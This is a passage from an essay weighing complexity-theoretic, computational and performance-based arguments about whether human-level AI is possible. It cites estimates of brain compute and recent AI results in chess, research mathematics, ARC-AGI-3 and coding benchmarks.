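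Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real engineers, who have worse data and must meet a higher standard, face a task at least as hard. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy", which will be wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning, and argue that dividing the work into parts would not help, because engineers who could quickly learn and combine the parts would have a fast method for the whole, which they argue is impossible.

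### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. The proof assumes a training method that works on examples of human behaviour, but applies it to examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples need not resemble anything people do, so the method could fail on them.

One could define AI-by-Learning to require success on examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. The proof then works, but it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

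Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to label these photographs should be intractable too. Yet the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 learned to do it. By the same reasoning, the proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones by their average brightness.

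A hard problem can have easy cases. Suppose someone has to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" by choosing which letters stand for true statements. This is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works if each condition mentions only two letters. To prove that learning human behaviour is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

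According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof allows only sources of examples that a fast program could imitate. This restriction matters because some tasks that require exponentially many examples from an arbitrary source require far fewer when a fast program generates them. But it doesn't limit the sources to human behaviour, because a fast program can also generate gibberish or the output of a cryptographic function designed to scramble its input.

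A defender might look for such scrambled material in human behaviour, since people with pen and paper can follow complicated algorithms, including encryption. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, no learner can predict the result from the message alone. But other people can't predict it either, so a program's failure would not show that it lacks a human capacity. Learning might also become easy if the examples included the person's intermediate steps.

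A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns over others. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of seven of the eight possible strings of three binary digits. If every labelling is equally likely, the eighth label is as likely to be 0 as 1, and no learner can do better than guess. Results of this kind are known as "no free lunch" theorems. Learning works in practice because some patterns are more common than others and a good learner favours the common ones.

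The 2012 image network had a useful bias of this kind. An edge looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph, so the network's designers reused small detectors across the whole image. A three-by-three-pixel detector for a grey image has nine weights. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to each of 10,000 units, with a separate weight for each connection, would take 100 million weights.

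Guerzhoy says the neglect of inductive bias is an obstacle to repairing the original proof, not the flaw in it. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But his objection to the second step means the theorem fails as a result about people.

### What the theorem would imply for children

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn to talk and act like the people around them within about twenty years, largely from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation, so a child's learning would itself be a practical method of the kind they say cannot exist.

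A child plausibly has much less to learn because it starts with wiring that evolution has shaped, but evolution had limited time to produce that wiring. It may have managed this because it did not have to match a preset target, and whatever minds it produced became the standard for human behaviour. Evolution could therefore have produced people without solving AI-by-Learning.

Both replies also help developers of AI. A system can have human capacities without matching human behaviour in detail, so developers don't have to meet the theorem's target either. The theorem allows any training method, so they could start from the same built-in structure as a child if anyone knew what it was. The theorem doesn't address how hard that structure is to find.

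### Computation done in advance

Hassabis and Manyika discuss why neural networks do so well on problems with an enormous number of possible answers. Hassabis suspects that some problems in NP have no fast solution, but he thinks the usual analysis leaves out computation done in advance. Training uses a huge amount of computation once and stores the result in the weights, which then narrow the search for each new question.

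His main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and an average one has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ shapes a second would need 10²⁸² seconds to try them all, whereas the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over thirty to forty years. It could then predict an unfamiliar protein's shape within seconds, and in a year DeepMind used it on all 200 million known proteins.

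The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, sequences. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and examined only those. If a network narrows the options at each turn to the five most promising moves, only 625 sequences remain.

The trained weights act as what complexity theory calls advice, which is information supplied before the particular question arrives. The blog post *Paper Review* describes training as a long and arduous process that finds this advice. A network can therefore be quick to use even if it was extremely slow to train.

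The theorems about hard problems concern the worst case, so none of this contradicts them. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best shape is NP-hard in a simplified model where proteins fold on a grid. Their result covers every possible chain, including ones designed to be difficult. Living cells mostly use proteins that fold reliably, because natural selection tends to remove the others. AlphaFold has to be right only about chains like these. Even for these, its predictions are approximate and sometimes wrong.

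Hassabis suggests that systems such as AlphaGo seem to find approximately optimal answers to highly complex questions in polynomial time. AlphaGo's results cannot show this, because polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, and AlphaGo played on only one size of board. It also played very well but not perfectly. Most complexity theorists expect NP-hard problems to remain hard in the worst case, even for a machine given a moderate amount of advice.

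Encryption is hard to break by learning because it leaves no useful pattern to find. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a computational complexity blog, observes that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people would expect from fast solutions to every problem in NP, but cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Designers of codes remove the regularities that a learner could exploit, whereas evolution did not favor removing them from proteins or sentences.

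The advance computation still has to be done. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast space of possibilities, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator that can generate more. Go meets all of these conditions, since a program can play against itself without limit and the rules determine who wins. Bringing up a child has no reliable simulator and no agreed measure of success. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are good evidence that structure can make a very large search practical, but they do not show that every human capacity has structure that is as easy to learn.

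### The brain's computation and energy

One way to judge whether the required computing power is attainable is to estimate how much a brain uses. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives 0.1 to 1 pulses a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each pulse, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

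Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. The total is nearer 10²¹ if each neuron requires an artificial network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate a single cell. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be required.

A billion seconds is about 32 years, so multiplying a per-second figure by 10⁹ gives a rough total for growing up and becoming an expert at something. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025.

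| Operations a second to match a brain | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Operations used to train Grok 4, compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as many |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as many |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as many |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | One two-thousandth as many |

On all but the highest estimate, developers already use more computation on one training run than a brain does in three decades, so a shortage of raw computation is unlikely to be what separates present systems from people. But Carlsmith's figures cover only the computation needed to run software as good as the brain's, not the computation needed to find it.

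The brain uses much less energy than the chips used to train AI. It runs on about 20 watts, so in a billion seconds it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common precision. It draws about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, for what may be a similar amount of computation.

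Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 100 million kilowatt-hours on such chips running at full speed, nearly 18,000 times the brain's total. The actual figure was probably higher, because chips seldom run at full speed during training and need cooling. But a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. The amount of energy is very large but clearly attainable, since companies already use that much.

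### Data and continual learning

The difference in data is even greater. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 95 million by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or more than 280,000 times as many. The ratio exaggerates the inefficiency somewhat, because the models also learned dozens of languages and a great deal of law, medicine and programming that 13-year-olds typically don't know.

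Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that counting words ignores most of a child's experience. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest language models. His point is fair for knowledge of the physical world, though much of what the eyes take in hardly changes from one moment to the next. It explains less about language. Blind children generally learn to speak well, so visual data cannot be the main reason a child can learn language from a hundred million words.

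Language models could learn more from small amounts of text than current methods allow. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. On tests of English grammar, the best entries have come close to models trained on far more text, though they have learned much less about the world.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues trained language models on only 200 million tokens, about 150 million words, with no limit on computation. They went through the same text repeatedly, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with enough computation, these methods would match their standard method trained on about five times as much text. A developer can replace some data with computation, but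 a factor of five is small compared with the difference in how much language a child and a language model learn from.

People also keep learning throughout their lives. Hassabis lists the inability to learn continually among the failings of today's language models. After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and it can use new information only while that information is in the context window or in a file the model can read.

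Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn as training continues. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a single-layer network. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a very small share of the least-used units to random weights.

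A related difficulty for language models is that learning new material can weaken what they learned earlier. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. It then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its performance on earlier passages declined as it was trained on further ones.

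Later that year Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed networks in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, an idea partly inspired by the brain. They reported better memory for long texts, though in models far smaller than the leading ones. These experiments suggest that the difficulty of continual learning depends on the training method, since changing the method reduces it, but they have not solved the problem.

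### Whether to count evolution

All these comparisons start at birth and leave out the evolutionary search that produced the newborn brain. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of animal life have performed about 10⁴¹ operations, 200 trillion times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. If developers had to repeat that search, premise 4 would be false for the foreseeable future.

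AI developers almost certainly don't have to repeat all of evolution's computation. Most of it took place in tiny animals whose nervous systems mainly controlled feeding and escape. Natural selection also shaped livers and immune systems, and it discarded nearly everything that individual animals learned, because genes don't record it. The result had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, only some of which concerns the brain. Finding those instructions by trying every possibility would be hopeless, but evolution kept partial successes and built on them, as people do when they improve a design.

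Developers also benefit from evolution and earlier human work. A language model begins with random weights, but its training text contains the results of thousands of years of thought by people whose brains evolution had already shaped. The attention mechanism and other parts of the model's design came from decades of research. Anyone who counts evolution as part of the computation needed to produce a brain should therefore count at least some of this earlier work as part of the computation needed to produce a model.

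Whether to count evolution depends on the claim. A child is a well-designed learner that manages with a hundred million words, so we can leave evolution out when arguing that such a learner is possible. But evolution's search is the only process known to have produced one, so anyone who argues that people will be able to design one has to include it. If evolution is counted, Cotra's figure is best read as a rough upper limit, and even that assumes evolution was not unusually lucky.

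If the brain's work is computable, a child's success shows that there is a way to learn with modest resources. This is strong evidence against the idea that human capacities inherently take too many resources to learn. It is much weaker evidence about gradient descent on trillions of words, because children probably don't learn that way. That method might fail to find anything as good as a brain, or it might need many thousands of times the resources to do so.

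## What the performance of AI systems shows about proposed limits

Many proposed limits imply that computers will fail at some particular thing, and AI systems are now capable enough for people to check several of these predictions.

### Which claims performance can test

If an ordinary computer does a task even once, without a person supplying the part in dispute, then the claim that no computer can do it is false, because everything an ordinary computer does is computable. Similarly, a program that does a task for $2,000 disproves the claim that the task needs more computation than anyone could afford.

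We learn much less from a failure, because a claim of non-computability covers every possible program, and a failure shows only that one program, trained in one way, did not succeed.

Penrose's main claim is about an idealised mathematician who can go on recognising truths without limit and without error. Machines and people all have finite records, so a machine's successes can't show that it has this ability, nor can machines' failures show that people have something machines lack. Performance can't settle claims about experience either, because a system might do everything a person does without feeling anything.

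Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Success at one task cannot refute this, since they can always point to another task, but each success removes one of the examples that made the claim plausible.

### Two predictions about chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could play chess even at amateur level. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. Dreyfus protested that he had described only the programs of the time. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart argued more generally that programs following rules could become competent at a skill but not expert, because experts rely on intuition built through experience.

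IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. This refuted the idea that expert chess requires intuition, but not Dreyfus's account of how people play. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, fit that account better. It learned by playing against itself and examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading program it defeated. Dreyfus seems to have been right that experience can replace much of the search, but computers can also learn from experience.

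Penrose made the second prediction. In *Shadows of the Mind* he showed a position in which the chess computer Deep Thought captured a rook and lost, although a person could see that leaving the rook alone would draw. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a similar position as a puzzle that people could solve and computers supposedly could not. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns. Blocked pawns trap all of Black's pieces except the bishops. The bishops all move on dark squares, so they cannot capture White's pawns, which stand on light squares. White draws by moving the king only on light squares.

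Chess programs rated the position as hugely favourable to Black because their scores gave great weight to the extra pieces. But when they played White, they moved the king back and forth and drew. A computer could also recognise the draw. As long as White captures neither rook, the king and bishops have fewer than 200,000 possible arrangements, and a laptop could check them all in moments.

### Research mathematics

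Penrose chose mathematics as his main example of human insight, so it is a fair place to test his argument. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Problems in its top level, Tier 4, can take a specialist weeks to solve. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. Epoch later corrected the collection, leaving 43 problems in the tier. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

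Somebody already knew the answers to those problems, but Epoch also gave AI systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A run with a fixed budget solved two, and Epoch reported five solutions across all attempts. That is a low success rate, and some of Erdős's problems are open mainly because few people have worked on them.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on harder open problems, found by an early version of Astra. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computation at the prices OpenAI charges for another of its models. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language that, like Coq, lets a computer check every step.

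On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, and that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a manuscript the company thought worth publishing.

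OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without a Lean version may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several famous claims that mathematicians had not yet confirmed, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The release also included a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said in late November that he did not know whether anyone understood this proof, which mathematicians had still not checked.

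Larger claims followed. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) and *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (Mint) describe the checks on OpenAI's results in the table.

| Claimed result | Announced in 2026 by | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem about fluids | OpenAI, September | The Lean proof does not match the written paper, but probably does solve the problem |
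| The Kakeya conjecture in every number of dimensions | OpenAI, October | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, October | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
| Yang-Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, October | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof in November, but the written proof was still unpublished |
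| The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with its model Claude, November | Lean experts certified the proof, but no readable version exists |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on computers, implies that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. If the disproof is correct, faster methods exist, though they may still be too slow for large puzzles. The disproof would not show that every problem in NP can be solved quickly. Limits on computing time often rest on unproved conjectures like this one, which a new discovery can overturn. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, so no such discovery could make it solvable.

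### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unproved until 2035. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge published his proof, 17 million lines of Lean code, on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

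1. Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people ran the code through Lean without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This is very strong evidence for a proof that nobody yet fully understands. It also settles one of OpenAI's claims from October, that a function central to the Riemann hypothesis is never zero in a certain region. The hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if OpenAI's own proof is wrong.

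Alpöge's contribution was substantial. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with calculating how long the series had to be. He has not published his prompts or said how much computation he used, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who did what.

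### What these proofs mean for Penrose's argument

If research mathematics required a faculty that no program can have, computers should not have been able to produce these proofs unless people supplied the decisive steps. A defender of Penrose could say that this happened with the Riemann hypothesis, since an expert steered the model. This is harder to argue for hundreds of results in many fields. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. However, OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so nobody outside the company can measure how much they helped.

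A defender could also say that the insight came from the human mathematics in the training data. Some of it certainly did. The Yang-Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. But human mathematicians learn from earlier work too. Once a network has such ideas in its weights, everything it does with them is computable. Even if people first reached those ideas by non-computable insight, using them to solve a new problem doesn't require such insight.

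This weakens the claim that research mathematics needs a non-computable faculty, but it does not affect the logical argument of Lucas and Penrose. Their argument is about truths that a given formal system cannot prove, such as its own Gödel sentence. Every theorem with a Lean proof can be proved in a formal system, so no number of these theorems could refute the argument. Blind search would also have found them given enough time, but AI can find some of them in days or hours.

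The certification of Alpöge's proof also depends on trust in Lean. Mathematicians believe that its rules never prove anything false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Penrose could call this trust insight, while his critics could call it a well-supported assumption that a program could also adopt.

Penrose also cares about understanding, where AI systems have done less well. Claude's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in words ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. The physicists who accepted the Yang-Mills proof said they did not claim to understand it fully. However, explaining a proof clearly is a capacity, so a single good explanation by a computer would refute the claim that no computer can explain such proofs.

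### New questions and new concepts

Solving a problem may be easier than inventing one. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says that today's systems lack the creativity to come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. He proposes training an AI only on knowledge available in 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026, he thought AI systems would clearly fail this test.

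*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) distinguishes several ways mathematicians have created concepts. Turing took an existing practice, a clerk's calculations, and made it an object of study. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to classify abstract systems. Évariste Galois asked why only some equations have solutions that can be written with roots, and his answer led to group theory.

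Gangloff suspects that current systems work by recombining familiar pieces and searching among the results. If they do, he argues, they cannot invent a wholly new concept, however long they run. He says that whether they work this way is an open, empirical question.

Even if he is right about how the systems work, "in principle" seems too strong. The definition of a group takes only a few lines of ordinary symbols, and a program that recombines symbols can produce it. The hard part is finding it among a vast number of possible definitions, most of them useless. Inventing a concept is therefore a search problem, which may take an enormous amount of computation but is still computable. The Riemann proof may contain a new concept, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell.

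### Contaminated and flawed benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores mostly show how good developers have become at preparing for tests. Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in publicly available software. Leading systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some problems had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign that the problems had been in their training data.

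Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. If the tests for all 82 flawed problems rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

Landgrebe and Smith also discuss SWE-bench Pro, which uses software that is not public. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the gap is partly because the newer tasks are longer and harder. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

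They accept that a flawed test does not show that machines lack an ability, and that models have also improved on tests designed to resist contamination. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines cannot cope with token sequences that were not in their training data.

An unsolved problem is a good test of this prediction, because its solution cannot have been in the training data. Contamination therefore cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That is a fair criticism of the results' originality. But using a published idea to solve a problem that the idea's inventors left open is a normal part of research, and it requires more than recalling an answer.

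Taken literally, the prediction has already failed in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could restrict it to environments that keep changing in unforeseen ways, such as a playground full of small children. Success in mathematics does not show that a machine could cope with such an environment, because the rules of logic never change.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI system scored 0.5% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

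On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The first score is the fairer comparison with other models, but the difference between the two suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already seen, which is a problem of memory and ordinary programming.

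Developers had six months to prepare for this kind of game, so the rise from 0.5% may partly reflect practice on similar games. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of everyday life. Still, the results count against the idea that computers can handle only situations whose rules they have been given.

### Open-ended research and long tasks

AI systems do worse when they get no reliable feedback on whether they have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Another model had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and newer models may do better. Still,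 the contrast with mathematics is striking, because an agent writing a proof in Lean learns immediately whether each step is valid, whereas no program can reliably assess the quality of a research paper.

Small weaknesses also matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will complete 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If its accuracy rose to 99.9% a step, it would complete 500 steps without error about 61% of the time.

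METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. The figure for GPT-4, from 2023, was three and a half minutes. Most employers would require a far higher success rate. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

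### Why failures are weak evidence

The games in ARC-AGI-3 do not require a non-computable process, although in March 2026 a critic could have cited scores below 1% as a sign that people have a faculty that computers lack. Astra succeeded at the games on ordinary digital hardware, which the models that failed also used, so something else held those models back. The same reasoning applies to FrontierMath, where the best score was about 5% in July 2025.

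A failure would be stronger evidence of a limit if it persisted despite large changes in training methods, data and computing power, and if people continued to succeed at the same task and theory gave some reason to think the task non-computable. None of the weaknesses described above fits that pattern. AI agents struggle with open-ended research and long tasks, but poor feedback and accumulating errors are enough to explain this, and people face both problems too.

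The second half of the Yang-Mills problem, which OpenAI's result does not address, asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he guesses a solution is "pretty far off", because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. If AI systems fail at it for years, the most likely explanation will be a shortage of ideas to start from, which has held up human mathematicians too.
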